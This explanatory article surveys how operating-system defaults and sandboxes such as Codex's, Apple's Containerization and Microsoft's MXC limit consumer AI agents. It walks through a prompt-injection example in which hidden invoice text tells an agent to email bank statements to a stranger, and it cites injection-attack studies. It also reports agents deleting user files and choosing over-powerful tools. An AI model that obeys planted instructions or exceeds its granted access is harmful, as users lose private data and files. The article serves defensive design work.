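# How operating system defaults set the safety baseline for consumer AI agents

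## Consumer AI agents and the systems they run on

A consumer AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions for a private user, such as editing files, operating apps or buying things. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for the person to act on, an agent moves the file, fills in the form or sends the message itself. What it can access depends on the operating system or cloud service it runs on, and therefore on the platform vendor that makes that system. The largest vendors are Microsoft, Apple and Google. Most people leave the vendor's settings alone, so the most important settings are the defaults, which apply when neither the user nor the developer changes anything. The safety baseline is the protection a user has without configuring anything.

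The products differ in where they run. People install OpenClaw on their own computers. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what such an agent can act on: the command line, the file system, the browser, stored credentials and messaging apps. Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for Windows 11 in October 2025 as an experiment. It works through the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Muse gives each user's agent its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in the cloud, and people send it requests from a phone app or WhatsApp, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). OpenAI's Codex is more for programmers than for the general public, but its engineers have published detailed accounts of how it works, and consumer agents work on the same principles.

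### The agent loop

An agent has two parts, a language model and an agent app. The model only turns text into more text. The app gives the model text to work on and carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The app assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. The app performs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer for the user. One user request can take hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *Agent loop* documentation describes the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code.

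Suppose a user keeps a folder of tax papers (payslips, bank statements, invoices, receipts) and asks an agent to sort it and email a summary to an accountant. The model first calls a tool to list the files, and the app adds the list to the prompt. The model then calls a tool to open the first file, then the next. After dozens of rounds, it has moved the papers into subfolders and drafted a summary. It calls the email tool with the accountant's address and tells the user the job is done.

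The model in this loop never accesses the disk or the network directly. It emits a request for other software to act on, so safety controls can block any request before it is carried out. However, whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex labels messages with a role, such as "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight each should carry, but the label only works if the model follows it. By the time the agent writes its summary, the user's request and the full text of every invoice are in one long sequence.

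### Rights that come with the user's account

When someone logs on to Windows, the system creates an access token, a record of the account's identity, groups and privileges. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. When a program tries to open a file, Windows uses the token to identify the user. A game, a spreadsheet and an AI agent run under the same identity, so they get the same access unless something restricts their rights. Other desktop systems also tie a program's rights to the account that starts it, with some exceptions. On the Mac, for example, an app needs a permission called Full Disk Access to read certain protected files.

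Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs with the permissions of a real user, so "it can do everything the user can do", and then explains how OpenAI narrowed those rights. Zhang and colleagues observe the same of OpenClaw and two similar programs, Nanobot and PicoClaw. They add that every component inside such an agent has the user's full rights, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any one component.

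This arrangement is decades old, and people have lived with it because an ordinary program's behaviour is mostly fixed before it reaches them. A word processor has permission to delete every photograph in the user's account, but its developers wrote no code that would do so unprompted. Malware exploits these broad permissions, which is why antivirus software exists. Much of an agent's code, by contrast, does not exist until the user asks for something. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents often use models to generate complex code for each prompt, and concludes that they should work without "the full authority of the user's session".

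Narrowing an agent's rights in advance is difficult. Windows has long had a native sandbox, AppContainer, which restricts a program to the files, network and devices it has been granted. Microsoft built it for apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Wiesen rejected it for Codex because a coding agent picks its tools as it works. Relying on the model to choose tools with limited rights does not work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a tool with modest rights would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

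The tax job needs access to one folder and permission to send one email. An agent that inherits the user's rights can also read or delete everything else in the user's account and email anyone.

### Prompt injection and plain error

Suppose one of the invoices contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send all the files in the folder to another address. The user cannot see it, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the page. If the model follows it, the app will attach the bank statements to a second email and send them. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, file or message for an instruction from its user.

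Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from content. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The usual cases can be fixed, but David C expects that designers will only be able to reduce the risk of prompt injection, not remove it.

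The tax folder example also meets all three conditions that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that a stranger may have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would stop the theft. But the agent needs the same permissions for its job that the attack uses, because it has to read the papers, some of which came from strangers, and send an email.

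Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, reported malware on a customer's machine that had planted an instruction file in the Downloads folder, where a coding agent would find and follow it. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* claims that just visiting a website can put the file there. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience. The case differs from the invoice example because coding agents are designed to look for instruction files, whereas invoices are not meant to contain instructions.

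*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the paper treats these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of what happens in daily use.

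Those models date from 2025, and newer ones resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent with the previous model. Anthropic counts resistance to injection among the areas of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed to resist about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious text, but 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages, like the one in the tax folder. These test results do not measure a user's chance of being robbed. Still, an attacker can send the same poisoned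 invoice to thousands of people at almost no cost, so even a success rate of 1 or 2 percent would make the attack worthwhile.

Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. OpenAI warns that Codex in its full access mode might perform "unintentional destructive actions". In the tax folder, the agent might mistake two similar bank statements for duplicates and delete one, or pick the wrong accountant from the address book. A filter that looks for malicious text won't catch these errors because they don't involve any. Limiting what the agent can delete, or whom it can write to, helps against both errors and attacks.

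### Where protection can sit

Protection can be built into the model, the agent app or the operating system. The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions inside documents and to check before doing anything irreversible. The app can withhold tools, ask for the user's approval or run commands in a sandbox. Below the app, the operating system controls which files, devices and network connections a program can use. If the agent runs on a cloud machine, the cloud service controls much of this instead, and the user's own computer may not be involved at all. The law can require a vendor to build a control or make it pay for a missing one, but it cannot directly stop an agent from sending an email.

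A trained limit works only if the model behaves as trained in the conversation at hand, with the particular documents in its prompt. Developers can test this only on a sample of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that seeing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Containment means enforcing limits from outside the model, so that they apply whatever the model decides. If the operating system gives the agent no access to the photographs, a hidden instruction to delete them fails even if the model tries to follow it. David C therefore advises designers to put more effort into fixed safeguards that constrain what a system can do, and less into keeping bad text away from the model.

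Even some limits set outside the model only appear to be enforced. To block internet access, an early version of the Codex sandbox for Windows changed settings that most networking tools follow, so that their traffic went to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", since any program that ignored the settings could still connect. OpenAI replaced it with separate Windows accounts for the agent's commands and a firewall rule that blocks one of those accounts from the network, whether or not a program follows the settings.

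Containment covers only what passes through it. The Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with the app, and Bolin points out that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An email connector may well be such a tool, and then even a perfect sandbox around the tax folder would not stop the second email. The code that enforces containment can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, and they note that a sandbox does not help if the agent app looks up a tool at a location outside the sandbox.

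A firewall also cannot distinguish traffic to a user's accountant from traffic to a thief unless someone has given it the accountant's address. That distinction takes judgement, and some vendors have begun to assign it to a system outside the agent. Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse but separate from it at the system level, and Sentinel must approve any Muse action before it reaches the internet. The separation is a form of containment, but the approval presumably depends on another model's assessment of the situation, so it may be vulnerable to some of the same tricks as Muse.

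### Available, on by default, mandatory

Whether a control helps an ordinary user depends on how well it works and whether it is running. Three words describe this, and every control in the following sections is judged by them.

A control is **available** when it has no effect until someone chooses to use it. One example is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer for confining agents and the code they generate, which entered early preview in June 2026. According to Microsoft, developers define the limits and Windows enforces them. MXC does not confine an agent whose developer has not adopted it, and the user will probably not know that this protection is missing.

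A control is **on by default** when it applies unless someone switches it off. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox where they can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the working folder and cannot access the internet. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes a profile named "danger-full-access", which removes the local sandbox.

A control is **mandatory** when neither the user nor the developer can switch it off. Phone permissions are a familiar example. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that apps on Android and iOS must declare their permissions in advance and get the user's approval before they can access certain data or features. Apps cannot skip this step, even for a user who approves every request.

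Microsoft announced Copilot Actions as disabled by default, which protects everyone who never turns it on. Once a user turns it on, Microsoft says, the agent in the experimental preview can reach folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures without further permission. That would include a tax folder kept in Documents.

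## How a vendor's default becomes a common standard

Microsoft chose which folders Copilot Actions can open by default. A choice like that can also shape software that the vendor did not write. This usually happens in four steps: users keep the setting, developers adapt their programs to it, the vendor uses its store and signing rules to keep out programs that ignore it, and rival vendors copy it.

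Developers have to plan for a default setting unless most people switch it off. When Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside Office documents) in files from the internet, one firm bought a code-signing certificate, which is used to verify a program's origin, so that its clients' IT departments would trust its financial model. The firm described this in a comment under Microsoft's announcement. Signing wasn't mandatory, but it was presumably easier than persuading each client to make an exception.

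A vendor that runs an app store can require developers to follow its rules if they want to sell there. Most iPhone apps reach their users through Apple's App Store, and Apple can refuse an app that breaks its rules. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), the German competition authority found that up to 60 percent of app publishers' turnover depends on Apple's distribution infrastructure. Few publishers can afford to leave over a rule they dislike. Microsoft's store rules bind fewer developers because Windows users can install programs from any website.

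Copying by other vendors is the least certain step. Since 2012, the iPhone has asked for permission when an app first wants a user's contacts or photos. Android asked for all permissions at installation until 2015, when Google adopted similar prompts. But when Apple began requiring a prompt for advertising tracking in 2021, Google did not add one.

MXC, which still depends on developers adopting it, is at the second step.

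### Lessig's argument that code regulates

The law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that technical choices of this kind are a form of regulation. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) lists four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the way people have built the world around them. Online, the architecture is code. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* states that code determines how easy it is to protect privacy or censor speech. Lessig thinks people overlook this because they equate liberty with freedom from government.

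Code can prevent an action that a law would punish afterwards. Apple gives each iPhone an advertising identifier, a number that companies can use to recognise the same phone in different apps. If a law banned reading it, developers could still read it and risk a fine. The iPhone instead gives a string of zeros to any app without the user's permission, so no one has to detect or prove an offence. Governments can also regulate the code itself, as Britain did when it banned default passwords for connected devices.

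In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) says code cannot stop regulating, so he asks instead whether it regulates in the open and whether it serves fundamental values. Open code regulates more openly because anyone with the skill can read it. He suggests that companies with closed code "publish their regulations, so the regulated can choose".

The main objection to treating code as law is that people can choose among many systems, so no single system governs them as a state does. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, a review of Lessig's book, Post (2000) makes the libertarian version of this argument, that decisions about code involve values but individuals can make them without a political process. Others object to the word "law" because code has no courts and the people who write it are not elected.

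The objection that users have a choice has some force for agent apps, because a user who distrusts one can install another in minutes. It is weaker for operating systems, since moving from Windows to a Mac means buying a computer, and nearly every phone runs either Android or iOS. A default also applies only to people who have not chosen a setting themselves. Still, "regulation" is a strong word for a setting that anyone can change in seconds. Researchers have tested many times how much defaults constrain people.

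### Experiments on default effects

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out group, who got something unless they declined it, with an opt-in group, who got it only if they asked. On average, the opt-out groups got it more often, by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points.

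White (2021) cites two classic results in *The Limits of Defaults*. Among new employees, 86 percent joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, and 50 percent when they had to sign up. In a study of organ donation, 82 percent agreed to donate when that was the default and 42 percent when it was not. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 percent of them agreed. This suggests that many people who stayed out under the opt-in rule probably had no objection to donating. A security control that is off by default may lose users in the same way, because people who would accept it if asked never look for it.

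Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Chance accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation between results. White adds that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent than the early studies suggested.

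To find out why defaults worked better in some studies than others, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two assistants rate each study on whether people would see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, and on how much effort it took to switch. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. Real policies can differ greatly in the effort they require, as in Chile, which once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

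The meta-analysis sorted its studies into consumer, environmental and health choices and had no category for security, so applying its results to firewalls and permissions takes some guesswork. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices, which the meta-analysis suggests may be because people have weaker preferences about them. Few people have strong preferences about firewall settings either, and many may read a default as advice from the company that made their computer. Both points suggest that defaults have a large effect on security settings.

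But a security setting, unlike a retirement plan, interrupts people's work each time it blocks something they want. Criminals also send people instructions for turning protection off, which did not happen to anyone in the organ donation study. Even if everyone keeps a protective default, harm may fall by much less than the default effect suggests, because attackers can look for another way in.

### The Windows XP firewall

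The experiments compared groups that differed only in the default they received. When a vendor changes a setting for everyone, there is no such comparison group. For most platform changes, then, the evidence only compares before and after, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result.

Windows XP came with a firewall in 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread by connecting to a faulty Windows service over the network. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many people had not installed it. A year later Microsoft issued Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections the computer had not requested, so a worm like Blaster could no longer reach a faulty service from outside, even if the owner had installed no patches since.

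Programs that needed incoming connections, such as multiplayer games, now had to get an exception, either during installation or by having Windows ask the user, and developers adapted. The firewall was on by default, but users could still switch it off.

It is clear why the firewall would stop such worms, but not how many infections it prevented. Service Pack 2 also promoted automatic updates, made some memory attacks harder and tightened the security of the service that Blaster had exploited, so a fall in infections after the update would not show which change caused it. In the same years, criminals were moving from worms to email and web pages, partly for reasons unrelated to the update. Network worms did not disappear, however, and Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, in part through shared folders and USB sticks.

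The XP firewall did not filter outgoing connections, so it would not have stopped a program already on the computer from sending files to a stranger, which is what the manipulated agent in the tax folder does.

### Office macros from the internet

Office already disabled macros by default before 2022. Opening a document that contained macros brought up a warning bar with an Enable Content button, and criminals wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. The 2022 change made this existing protection harder to turn off, a kind of change that the experiments on defaults had hardly tested.

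Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the block works. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. If a labelled file contains macros, Office shows a banner with a Learn More button and no button to enable them. To run them, the user has to open the file's properties and tick Unblock. Macros still run if the file is in a folder the user has marked as trusted, or if they are signed by a publisher the user trusts. Some files never get the label, including those that Microsoft's OneDrive service syncs to the computer.

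Organisations had been able to block macros in files from the internet through a policy setting for years, and Microsoft had recommended that they do so. Home users have no IT department to set policies, so they gained the most when Microsoft turned the block on by default.

Microsoft announced the block in February 2022 and began rolling it out to preview users in April. In July it withdrew the change from the main release channel because of user feedback. The Windows advice site AskWoody responded with a plea to keep going, *Dear Microsoft, don't give up on this please!* The rollout resumed on July 27, and the slowest business channel received the block in January 2023. Complaints continued, and one commenter whose company makes Excel reports told Microsoft that clients raised the matter every day.

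Attackers changed their methods quickly. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that the use of macro-enabled attachments in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175 percent. Containers helped attackers because the Mark of the Web applied to the container and not to the document inside. Once a user extracted the document, Office treated it like a local file and offered the old button again. Containers could also carry malware that needed no macros.

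The 66 percent figure is weaker evidence of the default's effect than it looks. Proofpoint's count ended in June, before the main rollout, so most Office users did not yet have the block. The attackers may have moved early because Microsoft had announced its plans. Wixey notes in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that Microsoft had also disabled an older type of Excel macro by default by February 2022. Proofpoint also warns that a single large criminal group can sway its data. The group behind the Emotet malware sent an unusually large number of macro documents in March 2022, then became less active in April.

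Later figures are more consistent with the default block having reduced macro spam. IBM's security research team, X-Force, saw 93 percent less spam carrying documents with VBA macros, the usual kind, in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March 2023. By then the block had reached every main release channel. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the block caused the drop, but few other explanations would account for why a method that had worked for years nearly vanished from spam.

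Attackers switched to other delivery methods, including disk images, shortcuts and replies inserted into existing email conversations. In June 2022 the Irish government's cyber security centre, NCSC Ireland (2022), was already attributing these new methods to the macro changes. Cybersecurity Dive reports a sharp rise in HTML smuggling, which hides an encoded program in a web page attached to an email, and then a wave of PDF attachments from December 2022. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals testing one technique after another and copying those that worked for others.

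All these figures count attempts by type, not people infected. They show that a default can nearly close one route of attack across the whole internet, but not that fewer people lost data or money. Constant experimentation must still take up criminals' time.

### App Tracking Transparency

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) with iOS 14.5 in April 2021. An app that wants the phone's advertising identifier has to show a prompt, and it gets the identifier only if the user agrees. Users can also stop all apps from asking. Before iOS 14.5, apps could use the identifier unless the user had found the setting that limited it. Cheyre and colleagues describe the change as a shift from opt-out to opt-in.

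The analytics company Adjust counted an opt-in rate for app tracking of 16 percent in May 2021 and 25 percent in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust reports that the rate among users who let apps ask was 38 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier. Its competitor AppsFlyer found much higher rates in 2025, just under 51 percent for France and 47 percent for Germany, according to IT Brief UK. The rate depends heavily on whom a company counts. AppsFlyer leaves out children and people who have switched off all tracking requests, since they never see the prompt. By either company's count, a large share of the people who could allow tracking do not.

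The effects of ATT are better measured than those of the firewall or the macro block because researchers could compare ads it affected more with ads it affected less. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) used data from more than 4,200 online retailers. Meta aims some ads at people likely to click and others at people likely to buy. The second kind depends more on data from outside Facebook, because Meta needs to learn who bought something. An earlier version of the paper compared the two kinds within the same advertiser. After ATT, the click-through rate of the purchase ads fell by about 37 percent relative to that of the click ads.

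The published version of *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* also reports that firms that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8 and 40 percent of revenue, depending on the method of calculation, compared with firms that had relied on it less. Smaller firms bore most of the loss.

App developers fared better than the advertising industry had predicted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared the App Store with Google Play over the 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on the App Store at first, but the number of apps soon recovered, and the study found no meaningful change in the number of user reviews or in ratings. Google Play is an imperfect comparison because many developers publish in both stores, so a change in their business in one can affect the other. These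 studies measure the rule's effects on advertisers and developers, but not how much tracking it prevented, which was its purpose.

Competition authorities then objected, mainly to the design of Apple's prompt rather than to the protection itself. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepts the aim of ATT but calls the way Apple implemented it neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French data protection law, so publishers had to show a second prompt, and users had to agree to tracking twice even though a single refusal was enough to block it. Until iOS 15, Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists the fine as under appeal, with no ruling on the merits as of April 2026. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple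 a further €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request.

The German authority imposed no fine. In August 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Apple, which rejected the authority's preliminary assessment but agreed to change the prompt. According to PPC Land, the warning hand and the word "tracking" will disappear, and publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data and will be able to combine the two requests into one. The authority had compared ATT with the prompt Apple uses for its own personalised ads and concluded that ATT steered people towards refusing, while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that the option to refuse is at the top of the tracking prompt and at the bottom of Apple's own.

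Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects these changes to make prompts longer and more complicated for users. The French data protection authority had advised, however, that small changes could end the double request and keep the protection. The French and German competition authorities agreed that Apple may protect its users more than the law requires. A vendor that sets a strict default for other companies faces less legal risk if it applies the same default to itself.

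### The Recall reversal

Public criticism can also change a default before it reaches users. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and lets users search them. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new class of PCs. The screenshots could include bank details, private messages and anything else on the screen.

Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an ordinary database. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, showed that malware running under the user's account could copy the database because it had inherited the user's rights, just as an agent does. Disk encryption did not prevent this, because Windows unlocks the disk when the user logs on.

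On June 7, less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that opening it would require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. A few days later it postponed the release. Recall reached the public in April 2025 as an opt-in feature, with its data encrypted and isolated from other programs.

Given the timing, the criticism very likely caused the change, although Microsoft had other reasons to be careful. In April 2024 a US government review board had called its security culture inadequate, and its chief executive had told staff to put security first. Pressure from users can also weaken protections. Complaints led Microsoft to soften User Account Control, the Windows prompt before administrative changes, and later to suspend the macro block in July 2022.

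Recall was also easy to criticize. Microsoft had presented it on stage a month before the planned release, anyone could understand what it did, and researchers could get a copy and test it. The list of folders an agent may open without asking is much less conspicuous, and few people are likely to campaign against it.

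## Isolating agent code: sandboxes and a virtual machine per container

A list of permitted folders protects files only if something enforces it. On a personal computer, that is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, disk and network. To read a file, a program must make a system call, a request that the kernel either allows or denies. Code that takes over the kernel therefore controls the whole computer. Isolation techniques differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the rest of the machine or has its own.

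### Four levels of isolation

The lightest technique is a process sandbox. The program runs directly on the user's operating system, and the kernel checks its requests against extra restrictions. AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux all work this way. A sandboxed program shares the kernel, the installed software and the real files in any folder it is allowed to open. It can reach anything the restrictions fail to cover, or everything on the system if it exploits a kernel bug.

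A container goes further and gives the program its own file system, network settings and list of running processes, so that it seems to have a computer to itself. Software companies use containers to ship a program with the exact libraries it needs. Containers on the same computer still share its kernel, so one kernel bug can expose the computer and every container on it. In 2022, for example, researchers broke out of containers with Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw that let programs overwrite files they were only allowed to read. The term "container" is loose, however, and Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), despite their name, are process sandboxes by default.

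A micro-VM has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that uses processor features to divide one computer into several. An attacker who takes over the micro-VM's kernel controls only the micro-VM. To get out, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices it provides, such as the disk and the network card. Designers of micro-VMs keep these devices few and simple, which also saves time and memory. Amazon's Firecracker, which runs customers' code in the cloud, starts a micro-VM in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, not counting what the software inside uses. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on the MXC project, cites documented figures of about 100 milliseconds and 100 megabytes for NanVix, a micro-VM that MXC supports.

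A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with enough virtual hardware for ordinary software and a desktop. More virtual hardware means more code that may contain bugs. VENOM, a flaw disclosed in 2015, was in the code for a virtual floppy disk drive, which many cloud machines included although hardly anyone used it. The flaw could let a program in one virtual machine take over the host computer. A full virtual machine uses more resources than a micro-VM but is not necessarily more secure.

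| Isolation | Kernel | Typical start time | Typical extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shared | Milliseconds | Almost none |
| Container | Shared | Under a second | A few megabytes |
| Micro-VM | Its own | A tenth of a second to a second | From 5 megabytes to a few hundred |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Several seconds to a minute | A gigabyte or more |

Some products fall between these levels. Google's gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so fewer reach the host kernel, and Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. InfoQ (2026) lists both among the options Linux already offers for agents.

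Stronger isolation makes it harder for an agent to break out, but doesn't limit what the agent can do with the access it already has. If an agent in a virtual machine has write access to the user's Documents folder, it can delete everything in the folder even if the isolation works as designed. For ordinary mistakes, such as deleting a bank statement that looks like a duplicate, the choice of shared folders matters far more than the level of isolation. A separate kernel helps mainly against code that tries to escape.

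### One virtual machine per container on the Mac

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which a Mac does not have. Docker Desktop, a popular container tool, runs all the containers in a single Linux virtual machine. They share its kernel, and a folder meant for one container has to pass through the virtual machine that holds the others. In June 2025 Apple released an alternative called Containerization, an open-source software package with a command-line tool named container. It gives each container its own lightweight virtual machine.

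To run an agent's scripts in such a container, the tool first downloads an image, which contains a program and its libraries in the same standard format that Docker uses. Containerization unpacks the image into a file that serves as the virtual machine's disk. It then has macOS start the virtual machine with a minimal Linux kernel configured to start quickly.

The first program to run on that kernel is vminitd, which Apple wrote for this purpose. It has only a few jobs, whereas the first program on an ordinary Linux system starts dozens of services. vminitd sets up the network, connects the container's disk and any shared folders, and starts the program the developer asked for. It then passes the program's output back to the Mac through a private channel. The small file system that vminitd runs from has no shared libraries and no basic commands for tasks such as listing or copying files,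 which gives an intruder few tools to use.

Each container also gets its own network address, so other programs can contact it directly and the developer does not have to forward ports on the Mac. This is mainly a convenience. A container on the default network can still connect to the internet, so a malicious script could send out any file in the folders shared with the container.

Apple says a container starts in under a second. Memory use is the bigger drawback. Early versions of the tool let each virtual machine use up to 1 gigabyte by default. When programs inside freed memory, the virtual machine did not return it to the Mac, so a developer with many busy containers might have to restart some of them.

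The container tool reached version 1.0 in June 2026. Developers can also use it to set up a container machine, a Linux environment that persists between sessions. This suits work that goes on for days, because installed programs and settings are kept, but anything a malicious script installed is kept too. Deleting a disposable container removes such leftovers, except for changes in folders it shared with the Mac.

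Containerization is a developer tool that runs Linux programs, so it cannot confine Mac apps such as Apple's Mail, the Mac version of a browser or an agent that someone downloads as a Mac app. Such an agent runs directly on macOS under the user's account. Apple requires apps in its Mac App Store to run in the App Sandbox, a process sandbox, but developers who offer their apps on their own websites can leave it out. Users benefit from Containerization only if the agent's developer runs its scripts in one of Apple's containers, which requires no action from the user.

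### Writing a policy for MXC

Apple's package offers one kind of isolation, while MXC offers several and has the developer describe what the code needs in a policy that looks much the same for all of them. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines the source code, which Microsoft published under an open licence in June 2026. An agent app gives MXC a command and a policy. MXC chooses one of the isolation techniques it supports, called a backend, translates the policy into that backend's own rules, runs the command and returns the output to the app. The policy stays outside the sandbox, so the code inside cannot give itself more access.

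A policy is a short text in JSON, a common format for settings, and has three main parts. The file rules list folders that the code may read, those it may also change and those it may not open. The network rules allow or block outgoing connections, and some backends can limit them to particular sites. The interface rules cover the clipboard, the screen and simulated keystrokes. Anything the developer leaves out gets a strict setting. Holmwood found that MXC blocks the network and the interface unless the policy opens them, but these defaults apply only when a developer chooses to use MXC.

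CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a short guide for developers, gives a sample request with one readable folder and no network access. Adapted to the tax papers, it might look like this:

```
{
  command: "python sort_papers.py",
  filesystem: {
    readonlyPaths:  ["C:/Users/Ana/Documents/Tax"],
    readwritePaths: ["C:/Users/Ana/Documents/Tax sorted"]
  },
  network: { egress: { default: "deny" } },
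  timeoutMs: 30000
}
```

The first line runs a script that the model has written. The script can read the original papers but cannot change or delete them, and it puts sorted copies in a second folder. If it mistakes two bank statements for duplicates, the user loses a copy but still has the original. The policy blocks egress, or outgoing traffic, so the script cannot upload anything, even if a hidden instruction in an invoice led the model to write code for that. MXC stops the script after 30,000 milliseconds, or half a minute. The policy does not mention the interface, so the script cannot read a password that the user has copied to the clipboard.

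In practice the list would be longer, because the script also needs to read Python's own files. Microsoft's software kit for MXC included functions that add the installed tools and a temporary folder to a policy. In June, Microsoft acknowledged in the README, the project's introductory page, that some of the policies its kit generated were "overly permissive", so a developer who relied on them would have had a looser sandbox than intended.

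The agent app has to send the email to the accountant from outside the sandbox, so the policy does not cover it, and MXC would not stop a second email either. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says developers can also put the entire agent inside MXC. But then the agent needs a connection to the email service, and a sandbox cannot control what a signed-in program does there, as CodeReport Global points out about online accounts in general.

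Someone also has to work out in advance what a program needs. MXC's audit mode runs a trusted program, records what it uses and drafts a policy. That should work for a fixed tool such as a PDF reader, but not for a script that the model has yet to write. Audit mode also turns the sandbox off, so Microsoft warns developers never to use it on untrusted code. For agents, the app's developer therefore has to choose limits that suit a whole kind of task, such as letting the code read one folder and write to another.

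### The process container on Windows

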